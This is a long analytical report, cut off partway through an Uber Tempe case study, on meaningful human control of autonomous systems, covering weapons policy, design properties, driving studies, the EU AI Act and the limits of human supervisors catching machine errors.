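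During the review conference, the ICRC used the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. But its detailed proposals rely heavily on limits that people set in advance. In an August advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) asks states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. Its position paper adds that humans must determine whether the attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute" are lawful. The ICRC (2026) also infers that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature.

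In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but named two omissions. The first was a ban on weapons that a person's presence or profile can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The second was a rule, included in earlier drafts, limiting targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank's military status doesn't change, but a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then and an unlawful one by the afternoon. The two proposals would keep the weapons away from surrendering soldiers and from targets whose status can change, so that no one has to decide at the last moment whether to attack.

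The 2023 edition of the US directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (3000.09) does not specify when people must exercise their judgment. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operators' intentions. If the weapon can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. This requirement works like the triggers in Baum and colleagues' agenda, and it is more specific than the December draft, which requires some means of deactivation but no request for human input.

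| | GGE draft, December 2025 | ICRC | US directive, 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
| A human decision on each target? | Not required | Not required for weapons it would permit | Not required |
| Weapons that select people as targets | No general ban | Ban | Possible after review by senior officials |
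| Legal force | Undecided | Wants a binding treaty | Binds the Department of Defense only |

None of the three adopts Asaro's rule for all weapons, though the ICRC comes closest on human targets. They disagree mainly over which limits an army must set before launch and who can enforce them. The Department of Defense can revise its own directive, and has been under presidential orders to do so since June 2026. A protocol would bind the states that joined it, but the experts have until 2028 to recommend whether there should be one.

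## Turning the conditions into design requirements and measurements

An engineer can build in a limit on how long a weapon may search. It is harder to build a machine that "responds to the relevant human moral reasons", because the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count, how a machine should recognise them or how often it must respond. The tracing condition requires somebody to understand the machine, but it also leaves open whether the machine checks its operator's understanding or the institution makes rules about who may operate it.

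Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, raised these questions and proposed four properties that designers can work on directly. The team of thirteen at Delft University of Technology included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, among them van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp. They took the two conditions as given, brainstormed ways to meet them and grouped the ideas. They illustrated the resulting properties with automated cars and hiring software, but did not test them on a working system.

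They hold that a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

### Four properties to build

**A stated domain of morally acceptable operation.** Carmakers already define an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a "moral operational design domain", which also covers what the system *ought* to do there. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but its acceptable use is to drive nails. Stating the domain supports tracing because people then know what they are answerable for. It also supports tracking if the system is kept inside the domain, where it behaves as people think it should.

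For the hospital robot, the manufacturer and the hospital would have to write down which wards, drugs and hours are acceptable, and which moral considerations apply, such as a competent patient's right to refuse. They could identify these by interviewing nurses, pharmacists and patients. They would also need to enforce the limits, for example with a digital map that stops the robot at certain doors. The property is missing if nobody can say whether the robot may take sedatives to the children's ward, or if the rules forbid it and the robot does so anyway. Moral limits are the hardest to enforce, since people disagree about them and cannot measure everything that matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not the machine, to decide when to depart from the domain.

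People and machines need **compatible representations**, though not necessarily identical ones, of the task, the surroundings, each other's abilities and who is doing what. A car is dangerous if the driver believes the automation is steering while the software operates as if the driver were. This property mainly supports tracking, because a machine can't respond to a reason that nothing in its software represents.

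In the invented hospital, the nurse believes that the robot checks each order at the bedside, but its software holds only the order as it stood at loading. The designers would have to list what the robot must register and what the nurse must know about it. A live link to the pharmacy's records would correct the robot's data. A screen that read "order last checked at 9.40 in the pharmacy" would correct only the nurse's belief, but it would be cheaper and would give the nurse a reason to ring the pharmacy. To test whether the property is missing, a tester can ask the nurse whether the order is current and compare the answer with the robot's data and the pharmacy's records.

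**Ability and authority that match responsibility.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on people and machines:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Ability includes having the time and tools to act. A driver whose car alerts them at the last second has the authority to steer but not the ability to avoid the crash. A manager who signs off a hiring program's list without assessing the candidates has a similar problem. This property supports tracing, because holding people to account without it would be unfair, and it supports tracking when people use their authority to correct the machine.

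The hospital would have to record what each person may change, what they need to do it, how quickly they can act and what they are responsible for. Suppose its rules make the nurse responsible for wrong doses. The nurse has the authority to halt the robot but sees only a drawer number, so can't tell when to halt it. The hospital can either show the nurse the current order or move the responsibility to someone who can see it. A job description that makes a person responsible for an outcome they cannot change is evidence that the property is missing, and that the hospital has built what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

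Tracing requires **explicit links to people who know they are responsible**, in two directions. The forward link means that anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences knows at the time that they are responsible for it, even though a machine will carry it out. The backward link lets an investigator easily trace a consequence to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may demand more than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did, because other people must be able to inspect the links.

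One way to produce them is a "values hierarchy", which connects a broad value to a norm and the norm to a technical requirement. For the robot, the value might be "patients' safety", the norm "no dose after a cancellation", and the requirement "check the order again just before the drawer opens". An engineer who deleted the requirement to save time would see that patients' safety depended on it, and the record would show who deleted it. If an investigator can establish what the software did but not who chose that behaviour, the backward link is missing. If the investigator finds the engineer, but the engineer says the choice was purely technical, the forward link is missing.

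### What the people behind the machine must specify

The four properties do not tell an organisation which people to include, but *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a procedure for deciding. The procedure draws heavily on work on automated driving but is meant for any autonomous system. An organisation first draws a diagram of everyone who can influence the machine. Users and remote supervisors are closest to the machine, designers and trainers are further away, and regulators and the public are furthest. This ordering resembles Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons.

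For each of them, the organisation must specify how their control reaches the machine, what knowledge and ability they need, and what backup exists if they fail. It must also specify how the arrangement improves over time, whether through users' experience, software that learns, manufacturers' updates, staff retraining or changes in regulation. In the hospital, the diagram might show that nurses report near misses to the ward manager but the reports never reach the manufacturer, so the robot's fault could last for years.

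Calvert found no explicit framework of this kind for healthcare, because clinicians have so far clearly been in charge of the machines. A hospital that adapted the general framework would have to state whether doctors, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a program's diagnoses, and when a doctor must review them.

The procedure is much more detailed about tracing than about tracking. Calvert's framework excludes the technical question of how a machine comes to follow human reasons. Unless someone tests the robot, a manufacturer could therefore complete the whole diagram and still sell one that ignores cancelled orders.

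### Feeling in control and being in control

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026), researchers at Delft turned three of the four properties into questions for drivers. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at the university. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated car along a country road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h, and participants had no pedals.

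Each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. Four of these drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel all the time. The other four used traded control, in which the automation gave the driver full control when they turned the wheel hard enough, and began to take over again about a second after they stopped.

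After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements on a scale from 1 to 10. One statement was "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", and others were about whether participants felt that the car understood them and whether they felt responsible. The researchers compared the ratings with measurements such as reaction time, steering force and how close the car came to a collision.

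Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster under shared control. They also intervened more often, needed less peak force and left more time before a possible collision. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also felt more in control, which is consistent with their behaviour.

When the researchers allowed for the type of control and for differences between individuals, they found that the later drivers reacted to the failure, the more control they reported. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Complacency doesn't fit as an explanation, because drivers under shared control reacted faster and also felt more in control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. If that is right, a driver who narrowly avoids a crash could report more control than one who prevents the danger early.

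Drivers felt more strongly that the car understood them when they and the automation pulled against each other less. However, the automation followed a path recorded in advance and did not adapt to anyone. A manufacturer could therefore raise this score by tuning the steering, without making the car respond to any additional human reasons.

Participants also felt responsible under both types of control. The researchers had told them that the system might fail and they would have to step in, and concluded that this warning was enough to make them accept responsibility, even where the system may have limited their ability to act on it. People can therefore rate their responsibility highly even when the arrangement is unfair to them.

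These results are preliminary. The researchers tested fifteen predicted links between ratings and behaviour and confirmed only the one between steering conflict and feeling understood (p = 0.001). If none of the links were real, fifteen tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce 0.75 false positives on average. The surprising result about late reactions (p = 0.014) could be a false positive, so it needs repeating with more people.

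Drivers on real roads also report feeling safe when the car is not doing what they want. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. Of 103 interviews, 99 were usable. A program searched them for words about safety or trust close to words about accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane. The researchers then judged whether the car in each passage had done what the driver expected. Adding up their counts for the four driving tasks gives these totals:

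| What the driver described | Passages in which the car did what the driver expected | Passages in which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting the car | 22 | 2 |
| Not trusting the car | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they expected, but this was also true in 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe. One driver felt very safe because they almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another had never felt unsafe, and braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast. Their confidence rested on their own ability to step in, which an interview cannot test. Tesla had selected the drivers partly by their safety scores, so they may have been more careful than most.

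Treating these counts as a measure of tracking has another problem. Suryana and colleagues counted a reason as tracked if the car met the driver's expectations. By that standard, a car that refused to break the speed limit for an impatient driver would fail. If Veluwenkamp is right that tracking concerns what really counts for or against an action, the interviews measure how well the car satisfied its driver, which only sometimes matches how well it tracked those reasons.

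### Measuring whether responsibility can be traced

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) assessed tracing as well as tracking in a second study of the same interviews, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. They found that how clearly one could assign responsibility depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were and which version of the software they used. Tesla had warned users of the test version that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they must keep their hands on the wheel. This warning gives drivers the knowledge that tracing requires, but it doesn't show that they keep it in mind on an ordinary journey.

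One proposition accompanying Suryana's later doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The simulator study can't test this, because every automated drive included a failure. If this is true, making a machine safer will tend to weaken its operator's sense of responsibility, and an institution will need another way to make sure people do their part.

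Researchers have also tried to express tracing as a number. In the "cascade" method, developed for automated cars, an evaluator scores each person involved on a six-point scale for four things: whether someone is exercising operational control, how far a human is involved, how well the person understands and can interact with the machine, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. The evaluator adjusts each score based on the earlier ones, and the last adjusted score is the tracing score. Because the scores depend on the evaluator's judgment, two evaluators could reach different results for the same driver.

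In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) looked for more objective measures. They report a 90-minute discussion among five experts and propose a test based on its results, though *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes their work as measuring control in a firefighting game.

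The robot they discussed explores burning buildings and makes routine decisions itself. It passes morally sensitive decisions to a human operator, such as whether to put firefighters at risk to reach a victim. Sometimes it will fail to recognise that a decision is sensitive and will try to make it alone. If the operator steps in, that is a hit, and if not, it is a miss. The hit rate is

hits / (hits + misses).

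Two of the experts thought this rate mattered much more than how often the operator stepped in unnecessarily. That may be true in a fire, but not in a hospital ward, where unnecessary interventions delay medicine.

The experts also warned against inferring control from results, because an operator who is fully in control can still make a mistake, and a good outcome can occur without such control. Many outcomes together give better evidence, but an evaluator still has to find out why the bad ones happened. If the operator was overloaded, the experts saw a lack of meaningful control. If the operator could not have known that a decision was sensitive, the designer may be responsible.

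One expert proposed a way to test operators' understanding of a robot without relying on their own assessment of it. The evaluator describes a situation, asks the operator what the robot will do, and then runs the robot in that situation to check the answer. In the hospital, the evaluator could ask a nurse whether the drawer will open if the pharmacist cancels the order now, and then try it with a dummy drug. If the nurse confidently says "no" and the drawer opens, the nurse has less control than they thought.

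Tracing has therefore received some attention, and even has a numerical scale. The larger omission is the link from an outcome back to the decisions behind it. The 2026 driving study asked people whether they felt responsible but did not try to follow this link, which its researchers thought would be difficult to do in a simulator. It is easier in an organisation that keeps records.

### Testing a whole institution

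A driver's or nurse's score shows little about the manufacturer, the managers or the regulator, whose reasons also count and who make many of the important decisions. To test control over the hospital robot, the hospital would have to involve all of them. It could stage the following exercises with dummy drugs:

- Staff try to send the robot to a ward, or with a drug, outside its stated domain.
- A volunteer playing a patient refuses a dose, and testers see whether the drawer stays shut and who finds out.
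- Nurses, the pharmacist, a manager and one of the manufacturer's engineers each predict what the robot will do after a late cancellation.
- The pharmacist takes the robot out of service during a busy round, and testers record how long this takes and whether the managers accept it.
- An outsider starts from a wrong dose, looks for the decisions that led to it, and asks the people who made them whether they knew they would have to answer for the result.
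- A nurse reports a fault, and testers follow the report to see whether it reaches the engineers and changes anything.

Testers should also ask the staff how much control they feel they have. The answers can't replace the exercises, but if everyone on a ward feels in control and most of them predict the robot's behaviour wrongly, that ward needs attention first.

The hospital shouldn't combine the results into one score. Suppose it rates each of the four properties out of 10, and the robot gets 9, 9, 9 and 0. The average of 6.75 looks acceptable, but in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' view, a system that completely lacks one property is not under meaningful human control. The firefighting experts likewise wanted to see the separate scores behind a tracing result, since these show what to repair.

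Some of these exercises depend on people the hospital cannot command. A manufacturer may refuse to provide access to its engineers or design records, so the hospital's contract or a regulator would have to require it. Staff may also behave better during an exercise they expect than on an ordinary night, which is a reason to hold some without notice.

The hospital still has to decide whether to use the robot. The firefighting experts opposed setting a pass mark for tracing, partly because the scores are subjective and partly because a pass mark would make the decision automatic. That objection is weaker for exercises whose results anyone can count. A hospital could reasonably refuse to use a robot that opened its drawer after even one staged cancellation, and use the ratings of how well people understand their responsibilities to decide what to improve next.

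## Whether human supervisors can do what the rules ask of them

A hospital in the European Union will also have to meet legal requirements for the people who oversee its machines. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put their name on them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use.

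### What European law requires

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable its supervisors to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much, which psychologists call automation bias;
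- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build measures for this into the system, or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

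The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The provider therefore has to make supervision possible, while the deployer has to find people who can do it. Neither article sets a maximum workload for supervisors or a proportion of errors they must catch.

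The requirement on over-reliance is weak because it covers only whether supervisors are aware of the problem. A nurse may know that people tap "approve" by reflex and still do it on the fortieth delivery of a shift.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. A separate duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendment also means that the AI Act no longer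 applies directly to products covered by the Machinery Regulation, and it lets the Commission write requirements for them under machinery law. If the law treats the hospital's robot as machinery, Article 14 may never apply to it directly.

An older rule, Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), is already in force. It gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces.

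In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored someone whom a lender then refused a loan, and argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the applicant would have had no effective way to learn the reasons, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

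A decision that a person formally makes can therefore count as automated. The ruling leaves open how strong the influence has to be. A bank might try to prove its employees' independence by having them reject a certain share of scores, but this would protect applicants only if the employees rejected the right scores.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that people usually don't do what oversight policies require of them. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how officials should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green defines oversight as a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or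 decision. He found that nearly all the evidence contradicts the assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably.

Some people defer too much to algorithms. In one study, London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Others override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges often overrule a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Green also reviewed the usual remedies and found that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine, and that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong.

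Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing defendants. The program predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the program can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. The ruling did nothing about the accuracy of COMPAS. Rules of this kind also help agencies and suppliers blame whoever was operating the system, which turns frontline staff into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

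Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. An agency first has to justify in writing that it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses are ruled out however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
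- If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make decisions worse.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would test any proposed supervision in the laboratory, first on laypeople and then on practitioners, and would keep monitoring it once it was in use. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse permission. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

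*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that enthusiasts and critics of human oversight cannot have a productive debate without saying what effective oversight is. It proposes that a supervisor needs four things: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Judges can overrule a risk score, but they may have no way to tell which scores are wrong, so many of the failures Green describes may come from a lack of epistemic access.

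A case that Green himself cites supports this reply. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a program that scores reports of possible neglect or abuse. A software fault produced wrong scores for some families, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of these errors. The staff had the caller's report and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit that information.

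The two positions are closer than they sound, since Green accepts human oversight wherever tests show that it works. The remaining dispute is over the burden of proof, and Green has the stronger case, because an agency that wants to use an algorithm has every reason to assume that its staff will catch the errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* takes a similar position, and regulators have moved towards it too. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. Green's point about legitimacy would hold even if supervision were perfect, because correcting every error in a surveillance program does not make the surveillance just.

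### What happened when people checked a machine

The largest recent test comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs.

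The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added numbers under a time limit and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group of professionals chose without recommendations. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

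The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model they no longer favoured women, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The fair model did not reduce their bias based on nationality.

Yet they did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the recommendation, but they departed from it so often that, on average, those with a model earned no more than those without. They still followed the generic model enough to take on its bias.

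The task was artificial, and the researchers did not test the models on new data, so the models' accuracy may be overstated. Interviews with 13 participants suggest how the findings could carry over to real offices. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

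A hiring experiment at the University of Washington used AI-written CVs and simulated recommendations with a controlled degree of bias. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants tended to reproduce the bias. The bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of recruiters, AI, and recruiters using AI, so it is too early to say how often recruiters make hiring with a biased program fairer.

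In medicine the problem can be that doctors rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions, background information about the patient, both, or neither. The background information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although two readings of the same image can easily share a mistake. The researchers conclude that, unless doctors can correct these habits, a hospital will usually do better to give each case either to a doctor or to the AI than to a doctor assisted by the AI.

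*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they overrated their own judgment, but tried less hard when the AI was confident. This combination is bad for supervision because the AI's confident errors are the ones that most need checking.

Asking people to form their own judgment before they see an AI's suggestion has helped in some studies but not in others. Researchers quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming a judgment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends collecting the human's and the AI's judgments separately and combining them, which proved more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Green also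 cites earlier studies in which a step similar to asking for an independent assessment helped. But in the experiment behind *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asking physicians for such an assessment did not make their oversight more effective. A likely explanation is that deciding first helps doctors keep to a judgment they are already able to make, but doesn't give them the knowledge they need to recognise a malfunction.

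Warnings have a modest effect too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition…* reports that people adopted less of an AI's bias after being warned that it could be wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had also been warned, but they still let some bias through.

### Three wrong outputs in 300

Even a fairly good supervisor can leave more errors than the machine would have made alone. Suppose a system produces 300 outputs in an eight-hour shift, each of them a yes or a no, and one supervisor checks them all. That allows 96 seconds for each, without breaks. Three outputs are wrong. The supervisor catches 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and mistakenly reverses 2 per cent of the right ones. The expected number of errors at the end of the shift is

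(0.40 × 3) + (0.02 × 297) = 1.2 + 5.94 ≈ 7.1.

Without the supervisor there would have been three. The supervisor removes 1.8 errors and adds nearly six, because there are 99 right outputs for every wrong one. If *h* is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor catches, *f* the share of right outputs that the supervisor reverses, and *p* the share of outputs that are wrong, supervision reduces the number of errors only if

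*h* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Here the left side is 30 and the right side is 99. If ten of the 300 outputs were wrong, the right side would be 29 and the same supervisor would do slightly more good than harm. A supervisor who was useful when the hospital bought a system may therefore do more harm than good once the maker improves it.

Several changes reverse the result, and some plausible ones do not. The rates below are invented.

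| Arrangement | Wrong outputs left | Right outputs reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Supervisor as described | 1.2 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Catches every wrong output, still reverses 2% of right ones | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Two supervisors share the outputs, with 192 seconds for each; they catch 70% and reverse 1% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| More skilled supervisor catches 80% and reverses 0.5% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
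| A second person must independently agree to each reversal | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Supervisor sees only 30 selected outputs, including two of the three wrong ones; original rates | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Same selection, with 16 minutes for each; catches 90% and reverses 1% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Catching more errors is not enough by itself, and on these figures doubling the staff is not enough either. Selection works well because it removes most of the opportunities to spoil a correct output and frees up time. Its weakness is that nobody sees the third wrong output. The system's own confidence is a poor basis for selection because errors the system makes confidently would not be selected for review.

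The second person would need little time, since they would check only about eight proposed reversals in a shift. But the calculation assumes that the two people make mistakes independently. Colleagues who have the same training and look at the same screen will often make the same mistakes, and the second may trust the first.

Telling the supervisor to be more cautious about intervening helps less than it seems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, how readily the person intervenes. In the standard version of the model, the supervisor above could reduce total errors to about 2.6 by intervening very rarely, but would then catch only a fifth of the wrong outputs. Reducing errors further requires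 greater sensitivity, which means better information, more skill or more time.

The totals also count all errors as equally bad. In pill dispensing, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a false alarm may cause only a minor disruption, while a missed error can lead to a wrong dispensing. In the example, the supervisor prevents 1.8 wrong outputs but makes 5.94 needless reversals, so the supervisor reduces total harm if a wrong output is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a needless reversal. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade when a reversal only delays a dose by an hour, but a bank could not justify it the same way if each reversal wrongly refused somebody a loan.

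### What a supervisor cannot provide alone

In 2025 researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, to agree on what effective oversight requires. In the resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three aims for the supervisor, in order of increasing difficulty: to take over when the system fails, to detect individual errors, and to work with the system so well that the two together do better than either alone.

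A supervisor can detect an error only if signs of it exist and arrive in time, and if the supervisor notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervening requires a feasible intervention and a person who is able and willing to carry it out. The hospital's nurse fails at the first step, however vigilant, because the screen does not show the cancellation.

A supervisor can contribute professional knowledge, attention and honest effort, but nearly everything else depends on the institution. Only the hospital and the manufacturer can put the current prescription on the screen. Management decides how many outputs a supervisor reviews per shift, which cases are selected, and what productivity target applies. Gaube and colleagues note that such a target may reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Feedback also depends on the institution, and a recruiter who never hears how rejected candidates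 would have performed cannot learn when to override the system.

Even supervisors' willingness to intervene depends partly on their institution. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so an employer that wants staff to stop an unfair program has to tell them that stopping it is in the company's interest, and act accordingly when they do.

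Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. A hospital could keep its pharmacists in practice by having them check some prescriptions without the software each week, but it would have to pay for the slower work. People are also poor at watching passively for long periods, as the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates. Training does little to fix this, but shorter shifts and a more active task might help.

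Some errors show only across many cases, as with the secretary agent that kept turning students away. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to real-time supervision. In the first, developers or safety officers look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. In the second, compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions* likewise suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot malfunctions at scale than a doctor under time pressure. Adding layers also carries a risk, since Gaube and colleagues found, when they applied their framework to hiring, that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

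An institution can test its supervisors by planting errors in the work they review. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score attached. A hospital could slip known errors into the queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients, and record how many its supervisors catch. If they caught 60 out of 100, the true rate would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent. The hospital would also have to count the correct outputs they reverse, since those reversals caused most of the harm in the example. The planted errors should be rare, because people who expect many errors look harder than usual.

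If the supervisors fail the test, the hospital can change their information, their workload or the selection of cases, and test again. It can also set limits in advance, so that less depends on anyone noticing a mistake in time. If none of this reduces the harm to an acceptable level, Green advises against continuing to use the system, even if a qualified person signs off every output.

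## Four deployments assessed against the conditions

When Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona, it relied on a trained person to catch the software's mistakes, and in 2018 one of the cars killed a pedestrian. The other three deployments assessed here are a robotaxi that passed a school bus, a trial of AI prescribing and a military targeting system. Each assessment covers which reasons the system should have tracked and whether it did, who understood the system and expected to answer for it, when people exercised control, and what the institution left undone.

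The evidence for the four cases is uneven. Federal investigators have finished investigating the first but not the second. The third has a contract but no results yet, and information about the fourth comes mostly from press reports. All four attracted attention because something new or terrible happened, so they can't show how often control fails.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone at the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving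 System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to be |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still, out of the way |
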